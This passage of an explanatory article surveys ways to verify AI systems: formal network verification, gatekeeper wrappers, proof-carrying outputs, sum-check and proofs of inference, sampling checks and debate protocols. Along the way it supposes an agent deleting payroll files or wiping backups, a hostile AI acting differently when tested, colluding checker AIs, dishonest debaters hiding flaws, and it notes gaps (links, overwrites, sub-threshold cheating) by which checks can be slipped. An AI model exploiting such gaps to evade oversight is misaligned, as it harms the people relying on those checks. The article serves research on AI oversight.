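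Agarwal combines the theorems into a trilemma much like Gumbau Mezquita's, in which no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. Agarwal adds that any two of the three are possible together. For ReLU networks, the first theorem alone proves the trilemma if P ≠ NP. The interval method is incomplete, which is why it failed to reach a proof before the split.

### The Alignment Trap

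Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule, but teaching a machine to be safe requires examples that cover every rule. Yao supports this with several theorems and four assumptions: capable systems are highly expressive, verification must cover the worst case, more errors never mean less risk, and society tolerates less risk as systems become more powerful.

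For the theorem on verification, Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on inputs that make it false. Proving this system perfectly safe means proving that the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. This problem is coNP-complete, whereas Katz's is NP-complete. This part of the argument is correct and needs only the mild assumption that a network can compute such formulas.

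Yao also claims that the result covers realistic safety requirements, such as an error rate of one in a billion, for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof doesn't support this. A single unsafe input among 2^m gives an error rate of 2^−m, and the proof works only for tolerances below that. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29. A system with 29-bit inputs has about 540 million possible inputs, and a verifier could try them all. For larger systems, the theorem doesn't apply at this tolerance, but the rule of three still bounds the error rate at one in a billion after three billion runs without an error, however large m is. That takes a lot of computation, but the amount of testing doesn't grow exponentially with the system's complexity.

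Yao replies to this kind of objection that a capable AI will search for edge cases, which makes every deployment a worst case. That is a good reason to distrust average error rates. But if Yao is right, the tolerance has to be zero, and the theorem then shows only that some systems are infeasible to verify. It does not show whether a developer can choose a system that is feasible to verify.

Another theorem states that safe systems have "measure zero", so that a random choice of weights would never produce one. The tiny network above is a counterexample. Its highest score for recent files is 2, and the wrapper deletes only above 2.5. Changing every weight and bias by up to 0.05 in either direction would still keep the highest score below 2.5, so the safe networks fill a region with positive volume. Yao's proof wrongly assumes that an arbitrarily small change can always make a safe network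 unsafe, even if the network has a safety margin. In Yao's own experiment, which used a looser definition of safety, 0.372% of 50,000 random systems met the standard.

Yao calculates elsewhere that safe behaviours become doubly exponentially rare as systems grow, but the calculation assumes that only one behaviour is safe, and even a task such as tidying a folder can be done safely in many ways. The part of the paper's argument that still holds is that it is difficult to write down everything people mean by safety. Yao's proposals include limiting a system's capability until somebody can verify it and building in constraints from the start, which are both forms of restricted verification.

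### What current tools can prove

Researchers have compared their verification tools at an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools completed the evaluation on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for giving up, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

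The winner, α,β-CROWN, improves on interval bounds by keeping a formula for each neuron where the interval method keeps only a number. For the tiny network, the straight lines that lie just above the two ReLU functions give

h₁ ≤ (2/3)(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₂ ≤ (1/2)(x₁ + x₂).

The sum is at most (11x₁ − x₂ + 4)/6, whose highest value is 15/6, or 2.5. The opposite effects of x₂ now partly cancel, so the tool can prove the property without splitting the problem into cases. When a bound is too loose to prove a property, α,β-CROWN splits the problem and repeats the calculation on each case.

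| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | 1.6 trillion | up to a million tokens |

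DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nearly 12,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition and about 21 million times as many as the transformers. The team that proposed the transformer problems deliberately made those networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers. The networks classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, verification tools still largely cannot handle transformers.

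Parameter counts make the tools look more capable than they are, because the properties are so narrow. For the small transformers, a tool has to prove that the network's answer stays correct when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Each proof covers only slight variations of a single picture. The VGGNet16 problems are similar, and some of them change only one pixel. A problem's inclusion in the competition also doesn't mean that any tool solved it.

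Often nobody knows the right answer to a problem in the competition, so the rules cover what happens when tools disagree. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the second must supply an input that causes the violation, and the organisers run the network on it. This lets them check a reported violation, but a report that no violation exists usually has to be taken on trust. One entrant, SobolBox, reaches the conclusion that a property holds by sampling, so its answer is only highly likely to be right. Rounding can also undermine a proof, because the real network doesn't calculate with exact numbers. PyRAT, which finished third, allows for rounding in its bounds.

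The organisers of VNN-COMP scheduled a seventh round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
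- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can bound the probability of a violation.

For the tidying agent, the world model might describe what each command does to the file server and how often the backup disk fails. The specification might require that every payroll record stays recoverable. The verifier would then have to prove that no sequence of commands the agent can issue could lose a record. If the world model gives the disk a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any night, and the agent may delete the other copy of a record, the verifier cannot guarantee a nightly risk of loss below one in a thousand.

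The best-known project based on this thinking is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched under Dalrymple's direction. Under the plan, AI systems would help experts write world models and specifications, then help produce a "gatekeeper" to check another AI's actions in areas such as balancing an electricity grid. Engineers already have good mathematical models of these areas, but there are no comparable models for a general assistant working on the open internet.

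Critics doubt both the verification and the world model. A proof about the weights of a frontier model would have to cover a network thousands of times larger than any in the competition, and a far broader property than the stability of one picture's label. Even with unlimited computation, the proof would hold only to the extent that the world model was accurate. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, considers a sufficiently accurate world model a strong assumption in an open, changing environment. In one example, an AI helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. Nothing suggests danger at the time, but a new pathogen later turns out to rely on nearly the same binding, and the work becomes useful for making a weapon. A specification written beforehand could not have referred to the pathogen, which was then unknown.

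Großmann accepts that narrower targets can be precise, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. The main reply to the critics also relies on narrower targets. The verifier can prove properties of a small gatekeeper between the AI and the world, or of what the AI produces, rather than of the AI's weights.

### Verifying the gatekeeper

The wrapper around the tidying agent is a simple filter that may be only a few hundred lines long. The proof about the wrapper stays valid even if the company replaces the model with one a thousand times larger, or with one that attempts to cause damage.

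Even this proof depends on a small world model. Suppose the wrapper checks that a file's path begins with the name of the scratch folder. File systems allow links, which make one folder appear inside another. If the scratch folder contains a link to the payroll folder, a path can begin correctly and still lead to a payroll file. The proof about paths is valid, but its author was wrong about what a path refers to. The agent could also overwrite a payroll file with an empty one, which doesn't count as a deletion.

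A gatekeeper often has to rely on tools that may give it wrong information. *CAGE* (2026) describes a way to certify a single action for a whole range of possible tool replies, and shows why checking each source of error separately is not enough. Suppose an agent is about to copy a backup to drive A, which has 100 gigabytes free. The reported size of the backup is 90 gigabytes, but this could be off by 5. The tool might also have confused drive A with drive B, which has only 92 gigabytes free. Checking the size alone gives a worst case of 95 gigabytes on drive A, which fits. Checking the drive alone gives 90 gigabytes on drive B, which also fits. But if both errors occur together, 95 gigabytes would not fit on drive B, and the backup would be incomplete.

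In general, suppose a drive has q gigabytes free, the reported size may be off by up to ε gigabytes, and the mix-up would leave Δ gigabytes less space. The separate checks then wrongly approve any reported size above q − Δ − ε and up to the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. Here, those are sizes above 87 and up to 92 gigabytes, so a sound gatekeeper has to consider both errors together.

Actions can interact in the same way. Suppose the rule allows the agent to delete a file whenever another copy exists, and the agent asks to delete both copies at the same time. If the gatekeeper checks each request separately, it approves both, and the file is lost. Großmann mentions a similar problem with language models, whose answers can each be safe but together provide harmful information.

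*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a way to combine such guarantees. One kind of certificate for an agent's actions uses Tony Hoare's 1969 method, which gives each step a condition that must hold before it and another that will then hold after it. For example, at least two copies must exist before one is deleted, so that at least one remains. With a separate theorem, the certificates for a system's parts can be used to calculate how much disturbance the whole system can tolerate.

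The same work shows that a correct theorem can be of limited use. Another kind of certificate concerns how much an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, shifts when somebody edits the text. The certificate never gave a false guarantee, but it applies only if a certain inequality holds. In tests, the inequality held for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30% of short adversarial queries, so most of the short queries had no guarantee.

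### Outputs that carry a proof

A company can also place no limits on how an AI works internally and check only the finished product. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this for ordinary software, under the name proof-carrying code. A program's supplier also supplies a proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier may find it very hard to produce the proof, but checking it is routine, because the computer only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

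Suppose the tidying agent writes a program to remove duplicate files and attaches a proof that, for every possible folder, any contents that existed before the program ran still exist in at least one file afterwards. If a proof checker such as Lean confirms the proof, the program has this property regardless of who wrote it or why. A hostile AI gains nothing by hiding its aims or behaving differently when it suspects a test, because the check depends only on the program and the proof. Rice's theorem does not rule out verifiers that may decline to approve a program, such as this one.

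The company still has to trust the checker, which should therefore be small enough for people to examine. The company also has to make sure that the proof is complete. Lean lets an author put a placeholder where a step is missing, and it tracks which theorems depend on one. *Proof-Carrying Certificates* reports that its proofs contain no such placeholders, and no shortcuts that rely on Lean's compiler as well as its small core.

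Most importantly, somebody has to read the statement the AI has proved. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. If the AI writes the statement as well as the proof, its intentions matter again, because it could choose a statement that sounds stronger than it is.

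Many things a company wants from an AI cannot be stated formally. Nobody can write in Lean what makes a letter to a customer tactful, or which old folders the staff still care about. Even for the duplicate remover, the proof covers only what the formal statement mentions. The program could rename every file to a random string of letters, or send copies to a competitor, and the proof would still be valid. The company can add requirements for file names and network access, but the AI's intentions still matter for everything those requirements leave out.

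## Checking a computation with less power than it took

A computer that has finished a long run can prove to a verifier what the result was, and the verifier can check that proof with far less computation than the run took. This doesn't conflict with the time hierarchy theorem, which limits a predictor that works alone. The computer still has to do the whole run, and proving the result usually adds a good deal more computation.

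### The sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. The verifier is very unlikely to accept a false claim. Most of the systems below use the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It checks the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to zero or one. As *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains, such a sum often has too many terms for the verifier to add up without help.

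Take the polynomial g(x, y, z) = xy + 2yz + 3xz. Its values over the eight combinations add up to 12. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. In the form that *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) gives, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 12. It adds up the values over y and z, leaves x open, and sends the result, 8x + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 12.
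2. The verifier picks a random value, x = 5, for which 8x + 2 is 42. The prover now has to show that the values with x = 5 add up to 42. It sends 12y + 15, and the verifier confirms that 15 + 27 = 42.
3. The verifier picks y = 7, which gives 99. The prover sends 29z + 35, and 35 + 64 = 99.
4. The verifier picks z = 10, which gives 325, or 22 modulo 101. It then calculates g(5, 7, 10) itself, also gets 22, and accepts.

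Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. It cannot send 8x + 2, which gives 12, so it has to send some other line, such as 9x + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, here x = 0. Unless the verifier picks that point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. With x = 5, for example, it has to show that the remaining values add up to 47, when they add up to 42. In the last step the verifier calculates g itself, so a claim that is still false fails.

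The prover has one chance in 101 of escaping detection in each round, so its chance of succeeding over three rounds is at most 3/101. In general the limit is n × d / |F|, where n is the number of variables, d is the highest degree of the polynomials the prover may send, and |F| is how many numbers the verifier can choose from. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of a bound of this kind. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier still needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g. If it chooses from 2^124 numbers and d is 3, the chance that it accepts a false claim is less than 1 in 10^35.

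### What the general theorems give

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. Multiplying two matrices of width 8,192 takes about 1.1 × 10^12 operations. To check the product, the verifier writes each row and column number as 13 binary digits and treats each of the three matrices (the two inputs and the claimed product) as a polynomial in those digits that equals the matrix's entries when every digit is 0 or 1. The verifier then picks a random point at which to evaluate the claimed product's polynomial and runs a sum-check of 13 rounds. Most of its work is evaluating the three polynomials once each, which takes a few operations for each of the 200 million entries, less than a thousandth of the work of multiplying.

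In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier are exactly those a computer can answer with polynomial memory, a result known as IP = PSPACE. One such question is whether a logical formula is true for all 2^m inputs, the problem behind Yao's theorem on verification. A weak verifier could therefore check the answer, but every known prover for such questions needs exponential time, so in practice nobody could supply the proof.

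Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum proved a more practical theorem in 2008. It covers a computation of S operations arranged in D layers, where the operations within a layer don't depend on each other and the layout follows a regular pattern. The prover's work is polynomial in S. The verifier's work is nearly linear in the length of the input, plus D times a power of log S. The verifier therefore saves a lot of work when the computation is wide and shallow, but little when it is a long chain of steps.

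Checking a language model's reply can be faster than generating it. The model writes one token at a time, but once the text exists, a single pass can check all the tokens in parallel, as in speculative decoding.

### Two computers and a referee

A verifier can also use two computers run by parties that don't trust each other, an arrangement called refereed delegation. Suppose both computers run the same program for a billion steps and report different results. Each has kept a hash, a short fingerprint, of its complete state after every step. The verifier requests both hashes for step 500 million. If they match, the computers first diverged in the second half of the run, and if not, in the first half. The verifier keeps halving the stretch that contains the divergence, and after 30 halvings a single step is left, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. The hashes match before this step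 and differ after it, so the verifier recomputes that step to find which computer is wrong.

The referee has asked 30 questions and recomputed one step out of a billion. It needs only the few values that the disputed step reads, rather than the whole state, and each computer can prove those values by building its hash as a tree of smaller hashes. For the file-tidying job, 55 halvings would narrow 2 × 10^16 FLOP to a single arithmetic operation.

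*Verde* (2025) applies the method to training. The two trainers record checkpoints only at certain steps, and the referee compares checkpoints at closer and closer intervals until it finds the first training step on which the trainers differ. This could help an outsider check whether a developer's training record is genuine, but a second party would have to repeat the whole training.

Both computers must get identical results from identical steps, or two honest computers would disagree. They therefore need software like DeepSeek's that removes differences in rounding. At least one computer must also be honest, because if both report the same false result, the referee has no disagreement to investigate. Duclaux and colleagues worried about this kind of cooperation between AIs that check each other.

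### Proving which model produced a reply

The customer of a hosted model can usually query only one computer, the provider's. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the customer receives only text and cannot tell which model wrote it. A provider could save money by using a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, give this risk as the motive for their own system.

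In a proof of inference, the provider first publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes the weights without listing them. After each reply, it proves that the committed weights and the customer's prompt produce that text. The proof works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using sum-checks for the matrix products. For steps that are not sums and products, the provider shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. The provider derives each "random" number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, instead of getting it from a live verifier, so the proof is a file that anyone can check later.

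Until recently, this looked impractical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. That estimate multiplies the time for one pass by the number of tokens. But according to Solberg's figures, one zkLLM proof takes 803 seconds and covers 2,048 tokens, so in principle a single proof could cover the whole reply.

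Two systems published in November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them per token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's system, Sable, proves runs of Qwen2.5-32B. The zkLLM figures in the table are for a smaller model than the one above and come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

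| System | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | 22 s, without a GPU | not stated | not stated |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 threads |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s on one core |

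Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce a proof as Solberg's own serving software takes to run the model. Compared with faster commercial-style software, the factor is about 90, close to FlashProve's 72 to 94 per GPU. At public prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

The check takes far less computation than the run. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, running Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP. Solberg counts 4.2 million hashing operations and 11 million large-number multiplications for the check. Even if each of these took a thousand elementary operations, the check would take less than a ten-thousandth of the run's computation. The check takes 19 seconds mostly because much of the software is unoptimised. The verifier also needs only the commitment, not the weights. So a checker doesn't need as much computing power as the system it checks,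 at least when the question is what the system computed.

### What these proofs leave out

The proofs cover integer arithmetic, so each system replaces the original model with an integer version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token as most likely as the original does at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and it scores 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. A provider that wants to prove its replies has to serve the integer version, and a verifier has to run its behavioural tests on that version too.

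Sable's proofs also leak enough information that a recipient could work out the weights after about 19,000 of them, so the system suits only models whose weights are public. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, which means they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. But by default each one checks a single token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. An optional setting covers the whole reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve's developers proved their protocol sound in Lean, but Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

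These provers still cannot handle long jobs. The tidying job has 200,000 tokens, but Sable ran out of memory at about 32,000 on a 96 GB GPU, and FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024.

### Checking a random part of the work

A verifier who has the weights can skip the cryptography, rerun some of the replies and compare the results. Rerunning one in a hundred takes about a hundredth of the provider's computation. The comparison can be very sensitive. According to MATS, a training programme for AI researchers, the method in *DiFR* detected 4-bit rounding of the weights from two output tokens, using compressed records of the model's internal state. It scored above 0.999, where guessing would score 0.5.

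The customer of a closed model has no weights to rerun. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes that the provider run its normal model, commit to a record of the whole computation, and then prove only a random sample of it. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples catch the fault with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

A provider could retry until the samples happened to miss the fault. With 315 samples, Song keeps the chance of fooling the verifier below one in a trillion even if the provider makes 2^64 attempts.

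Those 315 samples are enough only if at least half of the work is wrong. Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. The method protects well against a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, because nearly all of the work is then wrong, but poorly against someone who changes a single command. If the command that wipes a backup takes up 20 of the job's 200,000 tokens, a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them requires about 30,000 samples, by the rule of three. The method is also at an early stage. Song's example of a complete proof used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

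*Towards Verifiable AI* also opens only part of a committed record. Its check takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but its guarantee is not purely cryptographic.

### A valid proof of a harmful act

A proof of inference shows which computation ran, but not whether the result was benign. If the tidying agent wipes a backup because its weights and input lead to that command, the provider can produce a valid proof that they do. A valid proof is also possible for a system that behaves well until it receives an input no tester could supply. Song also excludes the truth of outside tool results, so a proof might cover every token the agent wrote without showing that the file server sent the listing the agent was responding to.

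The proof is still useful to a verifier because it connects test evidence to the system in use. An outside evaluator can test a model with a given commitment, and customers can then confirm that the same model wrote their replies. The proof would also help the company whose supplier displays FairBot but secretly runs a program that always defects. If the supplier must attach a proof that the displayed program produced each decision, the secret program's decisions will fail the check.

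### Debate

Many claims about an AI's work concern something other than which program ran. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping people judge such claims by having two AIs argue for opposite answers. Training rewards the AI that convinces the human judge.

Suppose the tidying agent claims it deleted only duplicates. Its opponent names one of the 4,000 deleted files and says no copy exists. The agent gives the location of a copy. The opponent answers that the two files differ in line 212. The judge compares that line in both files and settles the dispute without looking at the other 3,999 deleted files.

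Irving and his co-authors proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited power and play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion steps. Thirty of those 33 bits identify the disputed step, so this is refereed delegation again, with a person as the referee. The result counts bits rather than human effort, and it also assumes debaters of unlimited power.

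### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a debater claims that the 250-digit number from the factoring record is prime. A quick test shows both sides that this is false. The dishonest debater then divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these subclaims must be false, but the opponent can identify it only by finding a factor, which takes far too much computation. If the opponent picks a range at random, it will probably pick one with no factor and lose.

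Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose unplanned in earlier experiments. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, avoids it by requiring the debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with limited computation, but can no longer go straight to the disputed part.

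Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, tries to keep that ability. The two sides have different roles:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

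The prover says whether an estimate is too high or too low, gaining points in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right and losing points if it is wrong. In the factoring example, exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor, and the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing none. If the prover picks a range at random and says its probability is too low, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time. The tenth time it loses 0.9, so it gains nothing on average, and the estimator no longer has to find the flaw.

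### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, and the claim is that most of them are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

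For an argument with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- If the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover can secure an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, except on a small share of questions.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average score to at most (the share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The smaller the margin η, the more computation the estimator needs, in proportion to 1/η².

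A prover whose average score is close to the first figure must therefore be giving mostly correct answers. If the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated, the estimator can still defeat a false answer, but it may also defeat a true one.

In the theorem, the human judge only has to answer one narrow question, in the last round. But that answer is correct by definition, so the theorem doesn't cover a judge who is biased or misunderstands the question. It also applies only to questions for which both "yes" and "no" have an argument that a person could in principle check step by step. Whether an agent deleted a file that had no copy is such a question, but nobody has shown how to break down the question of what the agent intended into steps a person could check.

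With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the honest prover is guaranteed an average score of only about one in 4 million. The result is meaningful only if η is smaller than that, so 1/η² must exceed 10^13. This figure comes from an upper bound, and training might need much less. But many safety claims are less stable than the claim about the drug. "None of the agent's steps did damage" fails if any one step did, so ρ equals the number of subclaims at each level. By the theorem's bounds, the protocol then saves nothing over writing out the whole argument.

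The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the revised paper as authors in July 2026.

Experiments have tested little of this so far. The revised paper cites experiments from 2023 and 2024, which mostly use language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find "some positive signs" in them that debate makes judgements on standard datasets more accurate. In one, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who had not seen a story answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. These judges were at a disadvantage only because the researchers had hidden the text from them, and a short quotation could often settle the question. Their task was much easier than judging an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

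### Why a weak filter is in a worse position

Many companies check an AI with a filter, a smaller program that reads each request or reply and blocks the harmful ones. According to Ball and colleagues (2026), cited by Großmann, cryptographic assumptions imply that a filter much weaker than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful exchange. This may seem to contradict the protocols above, in which a very weak verifier can check a powerful prover's claims.

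The verifier in those protocols has two advantages over a filter. First, it checks a precise claim, such as "the sum is 12" or "these weights produced this text", while a filter has to decide whether a message is harmful, which nobody has defined exactly. Second, the verifier can question a prover, who loses by staying silent, but a filter receives only a finished message. If uncovering a hidden harmful meaning takes as much power as the model has, a weaker filter cannot do it alone, whereas a debater as capable as the model could uncover the meaning and show it to the judge.

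A company can sometimes give its own checks the same advantages. The tidying agent's wrapper could refuse every deletion unless the agent supplied the location of an identical copy, which the wrapper could confirm by comparing the two files. The agent would then have to prove a precise claim before each deletion, and the wrapper would not have to judge the vaguer question of whether the deletion would do damage. An email from the same agent to a customer contains no such claim, so the company would still have to filter it.
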